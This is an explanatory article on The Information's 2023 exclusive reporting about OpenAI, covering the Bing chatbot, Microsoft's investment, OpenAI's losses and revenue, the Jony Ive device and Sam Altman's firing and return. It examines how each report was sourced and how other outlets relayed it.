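# The Information's reporting on OpenAI in 2023

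## The Information, OpenAI and how an exclusive report spread

The Information is an American subscription news site that covers technology. In 2023 it published a series of exclusive reports about OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. The reports covered OpenAI's dealings with Microsoft, its losses and revenue, a possible device with the designer Jony Ive, its unreleased models, and the five days in November when its board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and he returned. The originals are behind a paywall, so most people who heard of these stories probably did so through another outlet's summary.

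### The outlet and its readers

Jessica Lessin, a former *Wall Street Journal* reporter, started The Information in December 2013. According to *Inside (The) Information* (2016), a profile in the *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR), she used family money and kept full ownership, so she had no venture investors to answer to. She bet that people in business would pay a high price for a small number of stories. In 2016, subscribers paid $399 a year for two stories a day. The price was still $399 in December 2023, when *How The Information has thrived in the past decade* (Roush, 2023) quoted a *Vanity Fair* profile of the site, and it remains $399 in 2026. CJR also described a $10,000 subscription for professional investors, which included private monthly conference calls and more access to the reporters.

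Lessin told Owens in an interview, *Inside The Information's paywall strategy*, that she put nearly everything behind the paywall at the start. Later the site opened at least half of its stories to anyone who gave an email address. A visitor who neither pays nor signs up typically sees a headline and the first few lines.

The site had about 45,000 paying subscribers in 2022. In late 2023 it had 475,000 "active readers", a figure that combines subscribers with readers of its free newsletters. Kinsey, in *Make media profitable again*, took that figure from *Vanity Fair* and calculated that the site would earn $47 million a year if a quarter of those readers paid full price. That would require nearly 120,000 subscribers, more than twice the 2022 count, so the estimate isn't useful. The makeup of the readership matters more than its size. In 2016 ten of the eleven most highly valued technology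 companies subscribed, as did Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, and Lessin told Owens that about half of subscribers, or slightly fewer, worked in technology.

Several reporters at The Information covered OpenAI in 2023. Amir Efrati, the executive editor, shared many of the bylines; he had helped launch the site after nine years at the *Journal*, according to his biography at The Information. Aaron Holmes covered business technology and cybersecurity, including a good deal about Microsoft. Jon Victor had covered Google's parent company, Alphabet, since 2022, according to *The Information taps Victor to cover enterprise AI* (Roush, 2024). Erin Woo had written about venture capital and startups at the *New York Times*. Stephanie Palazzolo, a former Morgan Stanley banker, joined from Insider on 17 July 2023 to write a newsletter on AI, according to a staff memo that Talking Biz News published. The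 team reported on OpenAI partly through its partner, its main rival and its investors, so leaks about OpenAI could have come from outside the company.

### OpenAI at the start of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT for free public testing on 30 November 2022. The company had begun in 2015 as a nonprofit, and in 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary, with capped returns for investors, to raise the money that large models need. The nonprofit's directors controlled the subsidiary. Their duty was to the nonprofit's mission of building AI that benefits humanity rather than to the investors, and they could dismiss the chief executive, as they did in November 2023.

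Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, had invested $1 billion in 2019. Foley (2023) reported in *Could OpenAI's ChatGPT make Microsoft's long-rumored Bing chatbot a reality?* that, with the investment, Microsoft's Azure became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to the language model GPT-3 in 2020. Microsoft did not get a seat on OpenAI's board, which The Information noted in November 2023, when the lack of a seat became important.

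Companies that sell shares to the public must publish their accounts, but OpenAI had no such duty in 2023. When its rival Anthropic later filed to go public, TechSpot's *Openai articles* listed what the filing would eventually disclose: revenue, losses, infrastructure costs and margins. The nonprofit that controlled OpenAI filed a yearly public return, as American charities do, but the return did not set out the accounts of the business beneath it. Microsoft published accounts too, but with annual revenue near $200 billion it did not need to itemise a startup. Outsiders who wanted to know what OpenAI earned or planned to release could read its blog posts and its executives' interviews, or wait for somebody to talk. People did talk, and in 2023 some of OpenAI's executives told one of its directors that everything to do with the company ended up in the press.

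### Reading the sourcing

A reporter knows an anonymous source's name and has some idea of how the source got the information. Readers get only a short phrase describing the source, and have to judge the information from that.

Two sources are better than one if they learned the information separately. If one told the other, or both sat in the same meeting, the second adds less, and readers can't tell from the phrase which is the case. "Direct knowledge" means that the source is said to have taken part in the matter or seen the papers, rather than heard about it from a colleague; looser wordings imply less. In the passage that Tsai (2023) quoted on his blog, The Information's story of 17 November 2023 on arguments among OpenAI's staff about safety cited "people with knowledge of the situation", without saying how many there were or calling their knowledge direct. Newsrooms share no standard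 definitions of these terms, so the difference in wording is only a hint about the strength of the sourcing. What the source knows about also matters, because someone with direct knowledge of a plan can describe it accurately and still be wrong about what happens, since plans can be delayed.

A document is a firmer basis for a report in one respect, because anyone else who has a copy can check the wording. On 18 November 2023 The Information reported that an internal OpenAI memo attributed Altman's removal to a "breakdown in communication" and not to "malfeasance". But a memo shows only what its author chose to tell the staff. Similarly, a transcript shows who said what, but not whether they were right.

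Sources also have reasons for talking. Some are worried about what their employer is doing, some are proud of it, and some stand to gain. In the first week of January 2023, OpenAI was in talks over a share sale that would value it at about $29 billion, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in *OpenAI is reportedly raising funds at a $29 billion valuation* (Morris, 2023). Shareholders had cause to welcome news of a large new use for ChatGPT, and people at Microsoft might have liked Google to worry. Self-interest doesn't make a claim false, and a self-interested source can be well informed, but it is a reason to ask which facts the source would have left out.

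The companies usually decline to comment, and readers can learn almost nothing from that about whether a story is true. The public relations site MediaSurvey reprinted a tweet in which Efrati wrote that not commenting is a thousand times better than lying to a reporter. A press officer who follows that advice will decline to comment on both true and false stories.

### The Bing report of 3 January 2023

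The year's first OpenAI exclusive to spread widely was Holmes's report that Microsoft was preparing a version of its search engine, Bing, that used ChatGPT's technology. beSpacific's *Microsoft and OpenAI working on Chat-GTP powered Bing in Challenge to Google* reproduces the opening paragraph in full. According to two people "with direct knowledge of the plans", the new Bing would use "the artificial intelligence behind ChatGPT" to answer some queries rather than just list links. The feature "could launch before the end of March", and Microsoft hoped it would help the company compete with Google. Foley, who has long followed Microsoft, called the Bing chatbot "long-rumored", but Holmes's report added a possible launch date and two sources.

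Other outlets then produced relay reports, which repeat an exclusive and credit it without confirming it independently. Reuters' *Microsoft aims for AI-powered version of Bing* (2023), which newspapers were carrying by 4 January, kept the attribution to two people with "direct knowledge" and the March forecast. Holmes had written that the technology would answer "some" queries, but Reuters described a version of Bing that used it without mentioning that limit. In the longer text that Rappler ran, Reuters added that both companies had declined to comment, that Microsoft had invested in 2019, and that Microsoft had already said it would bring OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E 2, to Bing. These additions were public record or non-answers, and none bore on whether the report was true.

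Reuters also left out details of the original report, which readers without a subscription could learn only if another outlet happened to carry them. Tech Newsday's *Microsoft partners OpenAI for Bing's upgrade* (2023) included two of these details on 5 January. Microsoft's 2019 investment had included an agreement to build some aspects of GPT, OpenAI's family of language models, into Bing, and it was unclear whether the current version of GPT at the time would power the new service.

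Axios' *Microsoft's Bing search has big ChatGPT plans* left out the two people and the March date, attributing the news only "per The Information". It added an account of how chatbots might hurt the sale of search advertising, a warning that ChatGPT "can also be confidently wrong", and a comment that The Information had obtained from ChatGPT on how it might improve Bing. Neowin kept the date but described the two people as "sources knowledgeable about the matter". *Microsoft and OpenAI Working On ChatGPT-Powered Bing In Challenge To Google*, on the discussion site Slashdot, put The Information's headline over text from Reuters, which was itself relaying The Information's report. By 5 January there was "a lot of buzz", according to *Microsoft Bing To Add OpenAI's ChatGPT Feature* (2023) on the trade site Search Engine Roundtable.

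The context other outlets added was not always consistent. Neowin put Google's share of the search market at 92.21%, while Morris, writing for *Fortune* on 6 January, put it at 83%.

Morris made a more serious change by writing that OpenAI had "struck a deal" with Microsoft to put ChatGPT into Bing, which he credited to The Information and its two sources. The opening paragraph of The Information's report describes Microsoft preparing a product and doesn't mention a new deal. Morris may have been thinking of the 2019 agreement, in which case he presented an old deal as news. He was more careful than the other outlets about timing, though, calling it unclear because of questions about the chatbot's accuracy.

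Bloomberg had its own source for one story from that week, although the story looks like a relay. The source, "a person familiar with the plans", asked for anonymity because the product roadmap was confidential. The Star in Malaysia ran the piece as *Microsoft hopes OpenAI's chatbot will make Bing smarter* (2023). It is stronger evidence than any number of relays because a second newsroom had found someone to confirm the plan, but nobody outside the two newsrooms can rule out that Bloomberg's source was also one of Holmes's two. By 10 January, Bloomberg was reporting as fact that Microsoft was working to add ChatGPT to Bing, in *Microsoft escalates talks with the chatbot threatening Google's dominance* (Bass, 2023).

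Microsoft (2023) announced the new Bing on 7 February, five weeks after the report and more than seven weeks before the forecast period ended. Goldman (2023), in *The 'Race Starts Today' in Search as Microsoft Reveals New OpenAI-Powered Bing*, reported from the event that it was a limited preview on desktop computers, with a mobile version to follow in a few weeks. The forecast was right, though a strict reader could object to calling a limited preview a launch. The new Bing ran on a model that Microsoft identified in March as GPT-4, which was newer than the ChatGPT model of the previous autumn. The careful wording "the artificial intelligence behind ChatGPT" fits that fairly well, and the open question that Tech Newsday had passed on fits it better. Outlets that simply reported that ChatGPT was going into Bing got this detail wrong.

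The forecast deserves some credit, but this was an easy case. The plan was well advanced, the people who knew of it were close to the people carrying it out, and a public announcement tested the forecast within weeks. Reports about why a board lost confidence in somebody, or what an unreleased model can do, get no such test, and a good record on product launches is only partial evidence that they are accurate.

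### Evidence of the outlet's influence

The Society for Advancing Business Editing and Writing, an American association of business journalists, gave The Information its 2023 breaking-news prize for the OpenAI coverage. In a note to her staff, which The Information published, Lessin named eight winners: Woo, Holmes, Efrati, Victor, Palazzolo, Anissa Gardizy, Kate Clark and Cory Weinberg. In a one-sentence comment, the judges called the stories "well-sourced" and praised their "good, real-time context". The entry was titled "OpenAI Fires Its CEO", so the prize recognized the November coverage, not the Bing report or the rest of the year's work. Lessin also quoted a warmer line from the judges, about being "ahead of competitors", but it came from their comment on a different entry, about the collapse of the trucking startup Convoy.

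Stories about OpenAI brought The Information many new subscribers. For the site's tenth anniversary in December 2023, Jon Steinberg of The Information reviewed the 100 articles that had brought in the most. Six were about OpenAI, the same number as Apple, compared with twelve about Google and seven about Uber. Most of the six probably date from the year after ChatGPT appeared. Lessin told Owens that big stories bring in subscribers directly and that sign-ups stay high for weeks afterwards, as people find the site by other routes. Reports by other outlets that credit The Information are presumably one of those routes, so it has a commercial reason to prefer news that rivals will repeat.

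This is thin evidence of influence on the wider public. Judges from the same trade gave the award, and the subscription ranking measures sales. Ben Smith, who runs the news startup Semafor, told *Vanity Fair* that Lessin had been "totally vindicated", but he was talking about her business model, and Lessin is an investor in Semafor, as the passage Roush quoted makes clear. The credits to The Information after 3 January are better evidence, although they don't show what readers came to believe. They show that editors at Reuters, Axios and *Fortune* considered another newsroom's two unnamed sources reason enough to publish.

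Critics of the outlet have focused more on Lessin's friendships than on its anonymous sources. Zuckerberg was a groomsman at her wedding, and her husband worked for him at Facebook. In 2016, CJR reported complaints that she was too close to the people she covered, and that selling them memberships and parties made this worse. Lessin replied that subscribers know which stories are true and tough, and that leaving those out would be bad for business. Her argument has some merit for subscribers, many of whom work in the industry and would notice a soft or mistaken story. People who read other outlets' accounts of its stories lack this safeguard, and usually cannot open the original to check it themselves.

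## Microsoft's investment, OpenAI's losses and revenue, and the Jony Ive device

No event tested The Information's reports on OpenAI's finances the way the launch of the new Bing tested its reporting on that product. OpenAI published no accounts in 2023, and the audited figures that leaked in June 2026 cover only 2024 and 2025. Checking the earlier numbers requires comparing them with documents other newsrooms obtained and doing some arithmetic.

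### Microsoft's investment

On 20 October 2022, The Information reported that OpenAI was in advanced talks to raise more money from Microsoft, citing one person with knowledge of the discussions. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the talks the same day, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reportedly in advanced talks to raise funding from Microsoft* (2022), and it was still unclear how much OpenAI wanted. The Information, citing several sources, also disclosed a 2021 share sale in which Sequoia Capital, Tiger Global and others bought stock from existing holders at a price that valued OpenAI at nearly $20 billion.

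On 9 January, Semafor's *Microsoft eyes $10 billion bet on ChatGPT* (2023) was the first to report the size of the investment, which people familiar with the matter put at $10 billion in a round valuing OpenAI at $29 billion. It credited The Information with the October report. Bloomberg followed the next day with its own sources, and Bass added that Microsoft would pay over several years. Fortune's *Microsoft is weighing $10 billion investment in OpenAI, sources say* (Mathews and Kahn, 2023) also cited its own sources, and cautioned that the $10 billion might include services as well as cash. That caution was reasonable, since The Information had reported in October that Microsoft's earlier backing included credits for its Azure cloud.

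Fortune then obtained documents. They indicated that Microsoft had already put in $3 billion, which was $2 billion more than the public knew, and that the new deal would bring its total to $13 billion, as Mathews and Kahn (2023), in *Inside the structure of OpenAI’s looming new investment from Microsoft and VCs*, reported on 11 January. Kahn (2023), in *The inside story of ChatGPT*, later set out how OpenAI would divide any profits:

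1. OpenAI's first investors recover their initial capital.
2. Microsoft takes 75% of profits until it has recovered its $13 billion.
3. Microsoft takes 49% until it has made a profit of $92 billion, while other investors and employees take another 49% until they have earned about $150 billion.
4. After that, those shares of the profits revert to the nonprofit.

In 2019 OpenAI told its investors, including Microsoft, to regard their money "in the spirit of a donation", according to The Irish Times (2025), but the 2023 terms were very different.

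Semafor had described the 49% as an ownership stake, but in Fortune's account of the documents it was a share of profits with an end point. When American and European regulators later looked into the partnership, Microsoft argued that it owned no part of OpenAI and had only a right to capped profits, Semafor reported.

In January The Information reported that the caps on investors' returns could rise by 20% a year, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft to invest ten billion US dollars in OpenAI* (2023). A cap growing at that rate doubles in about four years and is six times as high after ten, so the limit would have been much looser than the word "capped" suggests. Kate Clark, who wrote a column on deals for The Information, consulted two lawyers who had never seen such a structure in venture capital, and one investor called it "really bonkers".

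Microsoft announced a "multi-year, multi-billion dollar investment" on 23 January but did not give the exact size (Capelouto, 2023, *Microsoft announces new multi-billion dollar investment in ChatGPT creator OpenAI*). Bloomberg's headline that day gave the figure as $10 billion (Bass, 2023, *It's raining money for ChatGPT company OpenAI*). In August, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI on track to generate $1B+ in annual revenue* (2023) stated that Microsoft had invested $10 billion, without the earlier "up to" or attribution to sources.

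Later totals agree with Fortune's documents. TMTPost's *OpenAI To Give a $100 Billion Stake to Nonprofit Parent* put Microsoft's investment since 2019 at $13.75 billion as of October 2024, including its share of that month's $6.6 billion funding round. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion by the time OpenAI restructured in October 2025, when it received a 27% stake worth roughly $135 billion, this time in ordinary equity, according to a summary of Fortune's *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*.

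None of these totals separates cash from cloud credits. The distinction may matter less than it seemed to in 2023, because OpenAI pays so much of its money to Microsoft anyway. Semafor predicted in January 2023 that OpenAI would spend most of the investment on Microsoft's cloud. In 2025 alone, OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2 billion, more than Microsoft had invested since 2019, according to the leaked accounts summarised by 杨 (2026) in *OpenAI财务数据* on the Chinese site DoNews.

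### The 2022 loss and the $100 billion remark

On 4 May 2023 Woo and Efrati wrote in The Information that OpenAI's losses had "roughly doubled to around $540 million" in 2022. The article called the figure "previously unreported" and cited three people with knowledge of the company's finances. It attributed the loss to the cost of training models before OpenAI began selling access to ChatGPT, and also mentioned the hiring of key employees from Google.

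Fortune had published a very similar figure in January. Kahn wrote that OpenAI's 2022 net loss, leaving out employee stock options, "was projected at $544.5 million". That number is the total of the three projected expenses Kahn listed just before it: $416.45 million for computing and data, $89.31 million for staff and $38.75 million for everything else. The net loss would be smaller, because Kahn's documents also projected revenue of just under $30 million.

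Two weeks earlier, Mathews and Kahn had reported costs of about $544.5 million and a projected loss of more than $508 million. The difference implies revenue of about $36 million, close to the $35 million that Fortune's sources had given the day before. So the $544.5 million was a projected expense total that Fortune later mislabelled, and the projected loss was roughly $30 million smaller than the one The Information reported.

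"Previously unreported" is therefore defensible, though a little generous. Fortune had projections from the end of 2022, while The Information's sources were describing a finished year. OpenAI may have lost slightly more than it expected, or one of the three people may have remembered the expense total and called it a loss, since $540 million is close to $544.5 million. The first explanation seems more likely, because the sources could also compare the loss with the previous year's. Either way, the possible error is around 5%, and OpenAI lost more than half a billion dollars on revenue of about $30 million.

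Fortune's breakdown also supports The Information's explanation of the loss, since computing and data made up 76% of projected expenses. Some secondhand reports missed this point. Al-Sibai, in *OpenAI Is Losing a Flabbergasting Amount of Money on ChatGPT*, described the loss as money "spent" and treated it as a sign of how expensive ChatGPT was to run, although the chatbot had been public for only the last month of 2022. Al-Sibai noted that the figure roughly matched Fortune's, but Fortune's figure was for total expenses, so the match confirmed less than it appeared to. The Decoder's *OpenAI lost $540 million in 2022 developing ChatGPT and GPT-4* (2023) kept the word "lost" and the three sources.

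The same article reported that Altman had "privately suggested" that OpenAI "may try to raise" up to $100 billion over several years to develop artificial general intelligence, which the article described as AI advanced enough to improve its own capabilities. It attributed this to Altman's "associates" without saying how many. The wording was suitably cautious for a second-hand account of a private remark about something that might happen.

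Other outlets were less careful. Within two days, Dixit (2023) wrote in *OpenAI doubles losses to $540 million in 2022* that OpenAI was "now looking to raise" the money. In late August, Taylor (2023) turned the fundraising idea into a cost estimate, writing in *ChatGPT creator OpenAI is reportedly earning $80 million a month* that Altman expected artificial general intelligence to cost another $100 billion.

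The sum sounded extravagant in 2023 but turned out to be low. OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024 and $40 billion in a round announced in March 2025. A later report in The Information put the total at more than $60 billion and described early talks about raising up to $100 billion more. In 2026 OpenAI completed a single round of $122 billion, according to 杨. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported that by December OpenAI was seeking up to another $20 billion, having cut its target from $30 billion because investors were less interested than it had hoped.

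### Revenue and annualised revenue

In the May article, The Information also reported that revenue had reached "an annual pace of hundreds of millions of dollars" within weeks of OpenAI launching a paid ChatGPT in February. On 29 August, Efrati and Holmes reported that OpenAI was on pace to take in more than $1 billion over the next 12 months, which implied more than $80 million a month, compared with $28 million in all of 2022. That pace was far ahead of the projections OpenAI had shown its shareholders, according to one person with direct knowledge.

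Bloomberg reported the revenue pace on the same day, according to SiliconANGLE, which makes the figure somewhat safer, although Taylor credited only The Information.

OpenAI's annualized revenue reached $1.3 billion in October. On 30 December, The Information put it at $1.6 billion, citing two people, and reported that some executives expected $5 billion by the end of 2024, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s annualized revenue reportedly tops $1.6B* (2024).

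These are figures for annualised revenue, which The Information later defined as the past month's revenue multiplied by 12. Dividing by 12 recovers the monthly income:

| Date of report | Annualised revenue | Implied revenue for one month |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | $1 billion | $83 million |
| October 2023 | $1.3 billion | $108 million |
| December 2023 | $1.6 billion | $133 million |
| June 2024 | $3.4 billion | $283 million |

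The $1.6 billion figure is OpenAI's latest monthly revenue multiplied by 12, which overstates what it earned in 2023 because revenue was lower in earlier months. The figure also understates revenue for the year ahead if growth continues. The August forecast of more than $1 billion over the next 12 months was too low because revenue kept growing, and annualized revenue had more than tripled by the following June.

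OpenAI's 2023 revenue can be estimated at between $800 million and $860 million, depending on how smoothly it grew. Financial documents seen by the *New York Times* in 2024 showed monthly revenue of $300 million that August, up 1,700% since the beginning of 2023, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2024). That is 18 times as much, so OpenAI was making about $17 million a month at the start of 2023. The estimate fills in the months between that figure and The Information's.

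A second estimate comes from the documents, which put ChatGPT's 2023 revenue at $700 million and forecast $2.7 billion from ChatGPT in 2024, out of $3.7 billion in total. If ChatGPT's share was the same in both years, OpenAI's total revenue in 2023 was about $960 million. Both estimates are rough, but they are far below $1.6 billion and far above the $200 million that OpenAI had forecast for 2023. Revenue was therefore well ahead of projections, as a person told The Information in August.

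A revenue pace can easily mislead, because revenue has to cover the current year's costs before it can make up for an earlier loss. The headline of Taylor's article suggested that OpenAI's sales "could be edging high enough to plug" its $540 million loss from 2022, but its costs were rising. OpenAI lost $5.09 billion in 2024, according to the audited accounts in Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*.

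The best support for The Information's revenue figures comes from 2024. In June it reported an annual pace of $3.4 billion, which Altman had given to staff. Documents that OpenAI showed to potential investors, and that the *Times* saw, imply a pace of $3.6 billion for August. CNBC separately confirmed the documents' annual forecasts, as Fortune (2024) noted. The audited accounts, which the *Financial Times* verified, gave revenue of $3.7 billion for the full year. The June pace would be expected to come close to that total, because a month in the middle of a year of steady growth is near the average. A pace from the end of a year is a much worse guide to that year's total. OpenAI claimed $20 billion in annualised revenue in 2025 but took in $13.07 billion. Rapid growth alone could produce a gap like that, though Gizmodo suggested that "funky business math" could explain it.

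This shows that The Information had good access to OpenAI's numbers a few months later, which is indirect evidence for its 2023 figures but doesn't establish that each one was exact.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at $2 billion at the end of 2023, a quarter more than The Information's figure of $1.6 billion. The figures may differ because they are for slightly different dates. Epoch estimates that revenue grew at a rate of 13.8 times a year between March and December 2023, or about 24% a month, which would take it from $1.6 billion to $2 billion in one month. The Information's own figures imply slower growth in the autumn, about 11% a month, and at that rate a month's difference would explain only part of the gap.

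However, Epoch's figure is not an independent check on the press, because its dataset combines company statements with "reputable media reports", which typically rely on insiders or leaked documents. Epoch grades each entry by the quality of its source and compares reports where it can, but two reports may still come from the same person. Anyone who cites the figure to confirm reporting by The Information or its rivals may be counting the same leak twice. Epoch's growth rate for 2023, with a range of 9.5 to 20 times a year, also looks more like a measurement than the underlying reports do.

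OpenAI's own filing could eventually settle some of this. The company filed confidentially for a share listing in June 2026 and said when announcing it, "We expect it to leak" (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public*). It has since moved the listing to the first half of 2027.

Current figures are hard to compare with those from 2023 because OpenAI calculates annualised revenue differently from The Information's simple formula. OpenAI combines income from active subscriptions with a yearly projection of how much customers will use its products, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). By OpenAI's measure, annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November 2026, about the same as two months earlier.

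### The Jony Ive device

On 26 September 2023, Lessin, The Information's owner, and Palazzolo reported that Altman and Jony Ive, who designed the iPhone at Apple, had been talking about making a new AI device. They cited two people who knew of the conversations. One of the two said that Masayoshi Son, the head of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, had talked to both men about the idea. It was unclear whether Son would stay involved.

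The project was at an early stage, with no settled features or target market, according to SiliconANGLE's *‘AiPhone’?* (2023). A day later, the *Financial Times* described the possible product as an "iPhone for artificial intelligence", the phrase that gave the story its popular image, though The Information had reported only a discussion about a device. SiliconANGLE considered whether the device might be a data-centre system that would let companies run OpenAI's models on their own premises, and noted that Altman had already invested in Humane, a startup making a wearable AI device.

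The story reported only that two people were in talks, so it would have been true even if the talks had produced nothing. They did lead to a project, which Ive confirmed in 2024, and in 2025 OpenAI bought io, Ive's hardware startup, for $6.5 billion. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI was still working on a consumer device with Ive's design company in November 2025, which rules out SiliconANGLE's data-centre guess. Apple filed a lawsuit in 2026.

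## The firing and return of Sam Altman

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman as chief executive. Late the following Tuesday he reached an agreement in principle to return, as Efrati reported in *Sam Altman to Return as OpenAI CEO*. In between, the company had two interim chief executives, and almost all of its 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. The board's only public reason was that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with it, and it gave no examples. Reporters spent the next five days looking for a fuller explanation, and The Information published one of the earliest, which was a dispute over AI safety.

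### The coverage hour by hour

The Information ran short, time-stamped briefings alongside its longer stories. Its OpenAI briefings mixed the site's own reporting with news publicly available elsewhere. Times are Pacific.

| Time of briefing | News | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fri 17 Nov, 1:00 pm | Board fires Altman | Board's public statement |
| Fri, 1:42 pm | OpenAI prepares a staff meeting | Apparently inside information |
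| Fri, 7:13 pm | Split over AI safety | Own exclusive |
| Fri, 9:30 pm | Greg Brockman's timeline of the firing | Brockman's post on X |
| Sat 18 Nov, 10:58 am | "Breakdown in communication" | Internal memo |
| Sat, 3:47 pm | Investors push for Altman's return | Unclear; a rival had it too |
| Sun 19 Nov, 6:34 am | Hedge fund Third Point criticises the board | Third Point's own comments |
| Mon 20 Nov, 12:17 am | Altman and Brockman to join Microsoft | Post on X by Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive |
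| Mon, 6:49 am | Staff threaten to quit | Letter signed by staff |
| Mon, 9:33 am | Investors still hope for Altman's return | People familiar with the matter |

About half of these items relayed what others had said or written. The first headline, which said that OpenAI had ousted Altman "for Misleading Board", went slightly beyond its source, because the board's phrase could equally mean that he had left things out. The Wall Street Journal covered the investors' campaign the same weekend under a nearly identical headline, *OpenAI Investors Try to Get Sam Altman Back as CEO*, and it is hard to tell which publication had the story first.

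### How the other exclusives held up

On Friday night three senior researchers resigned: Jakub Pachocki, the director of research; Aleksander Madry, who led a team evaluating risks from AI; and Szymon Sidor. The Information cited several people who said the three had told associates about their resignations. The Journal also wrote that weekend that "a spate of high-level researchers" had resigned.

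On Saturday The Information obtained a memo in which Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the company was "optimistic" about bringing Altman and Brockman back, according to Deccan Herald's *OpenAI 'optimistic' it can bring back Sam Altman, Greg Brockman* (2023). A day later Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the directors who had fired Altman, told staff that Altman would not return and that Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, would be interim chief executive. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fiasco* reproduces the opening of The Information's story, which attributed both points to Sutskever and noted that the decision contradicted what executives had told staff on Saturday. TechCentral's *Sam Altman will not return to OpenAI* (2023), a republished news agency story, also attributes them to Sutskever.

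Shear confirmed his appointment within hours. Sutskever's statement that Altman would not return was out of date by Tuesday night, and Kwon's optimism about a return, which had looked foolish on Sunday, turned out to be justified. Both stories accurately reported what Sutskever and Kwon had told the staff, but neither man controlled the outcome.

The next story had weaker support. Relying on one source, Efrati wrote in The Information that dozens of staff had "internally announced they were quitting" after hearing from Sutskever. The headline shortened this to "Dozens of Staffers Quit". Nobody seems to have confirmed the number, and the threat to quit lost its purpose once Altman was back. An update accurately reported Nadella's statement that he "had hired" Altman and Brockman, but the hires never went through. At the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, Nadella described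 contingency plans to hire them.

On Monday The Information reported that more than 100 OpenAI customers had contacted its rival Anthropic over the weekend, according to "someone familiar with the situation". It described customers as "looking for the exits" and warned of an exodus that "could devastate the startup". Fortune (2023) repeated the count the next day. The people best placed to know the count would work for Anthropic or advise it, and would have had an obvious interest in the story. Contacting a rival also doesn't commit a customer to switching. The Information's own figures for OpenAI's revenue kept rising through December and show no sign of an exodus. A later Journal report, summarised by PYMNTS, described wary customers and companies licensing AI from several suppliers, a trend that had begun before November and that the weekend may have accelerated.

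The Information's story about the Anthropic merger proposal was better. A person with direct knowledge told Palazzolo that OpenAI's board had approached Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about merging the companies, as part of trying to persuade him to replace Altman. Amodei quickly turned down the job, and The Information said it was unclear whether the merger proposal had led to serious discussion. According to TechCentral's *OpenAI board ‘approached Anthropic CEO about merger’* (2023), two people briefed on the matter then told Reuters that Amodei had declined both the job and the merger.

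Two years later, Sutskever testified in a deposition that Anthropic had at first expressed "excitement" about a merger, The Information reported when the deposition became public. His testimony confirms that the two sides discussed a merger and suggests that Anthropic was keener than the 2023 reports had indicated. Palazzolo had written in her newsletter for The Information that the idea "didn't get very far", which is consistent with Anthropic having been briefly interested. In the same newsletter, she named four people the board had approached about the top job: Amodei, Shear, the former GitHub chief Nat Friedman and Alex Wang of Scale AI.

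In its last exclusive of the week, The Information reported that Altman had agreed, as part of the terms of his return, to an internal investigation into the conduct that led the board to fire him, according to *Sam Altman agrees to internal investigation after return to OpenAI* (Swastik, 2023). Altman and Brockman also gave up their board seats. Marcus argued in *Massive Scoop from The Information* that these concessions did not fit the popular picture of a clumsy or self-interested board, and suggested that "something real happened". On 8 December, OpenAI (2023) confirmed the investigation and named the law firm WilmerHale to conduct it. Altman regained his board seat the following March.

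### The safety report

The story that best explained the firing appeared on Friday evening, about six hours after The Information's first briefing on it. Citing people with knowledge of the situation, Victor, Palazzolo, Gardizy and Efrati wrote that the ouster "followed internal arguments among employees" about whether OpenAI was developing AI safely enough. The word "followed" places the arguments before the firing without making them its cause.

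The reporters also had a transcript of the staff meeting held that afternoon, which showed at least two employees asking Sutskever whether the firing amounted to a "coup" or a "hostile takeover". The transcript is good evidence that they asked, but the story's next sentence is much less well supported. It said that to some employees, the question "implied that Sutskever may have felt" that Altman was commercialising the technology too quickly, at the expense of safety. The only motive in the story was therefore a guess by unnamed employees about Sutskever's thinking, based on a question that other employees had asked him. The question indicates what the employees who asked it suspected, but it doesn't mention safety or indicate what Sutskever thought.

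Later testimony also suggests a possible source for the word "coup." Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who voted to fire Altman, testified that the board heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say, "There's been an evil coup," according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Her account is second-hand and does not establish that the calls came before the meeting. If they did, the employees may have been repeating Altman's side of the dispute.

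The headlines were worded less carefully than the text. The full story described a disagreement among "employees", while the briefing that advertised it described a split among OpenAI's "leaders" and added that the divisions "could explain why Altman departed abruptly". The difference matters because only one of the four directors who fired Altman, Sutskever, worked at OpenAI. An argument among staff could have influenced the other three only if they knew about it.

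The Information nevertheless kept pointing to disagreements over safety. It wrote that the resignations of Pachocki, Madry and Sidor "underscore long-simmering divisions" over safety practices. Madry's resignation fits this explanation poorly, because his job was to evaluate the dangers of AI and he quit after the board removed Altman, who was supposedly neglecting them. On Tuesday Palazzolo's newsletter still referred to "the divisions around AI safety leading up to Altman's ouster", a day after Shear had publicly denied that the board fired Altman over a specific disagreement on safety.

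### What rival newsrooms reported

Bloomberg's account, which The Japan Times carried, resembled The Information's but made a stronger claim. One person familiar with the matter said that Altman had disagreed with the board itself, and Sutskever in particular, about safety, the speed of development and commercialisation. Bloomberg added that Altman's outside ambitions may have played a role. He was seeking tens of billions of dollars from Middle Eastern sovereign wealth funds for a company to make AI chips, and backing from Masayoshi Son of SoftBank for the device project with Jony Ive that The Information had revealed in September.

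The Journal was more cautious, writing that the exact reason for the firing "couldn't be determined". It reported weeks of tension over the rapid expansion of OpenAI's commercial products, to which some directors objected. Three newsrooms had therefore heard about a dispute over safety or commerce, which is some evidence that it happened, though their sources may have overlapped. None of them could show that the dispute decided the vote.

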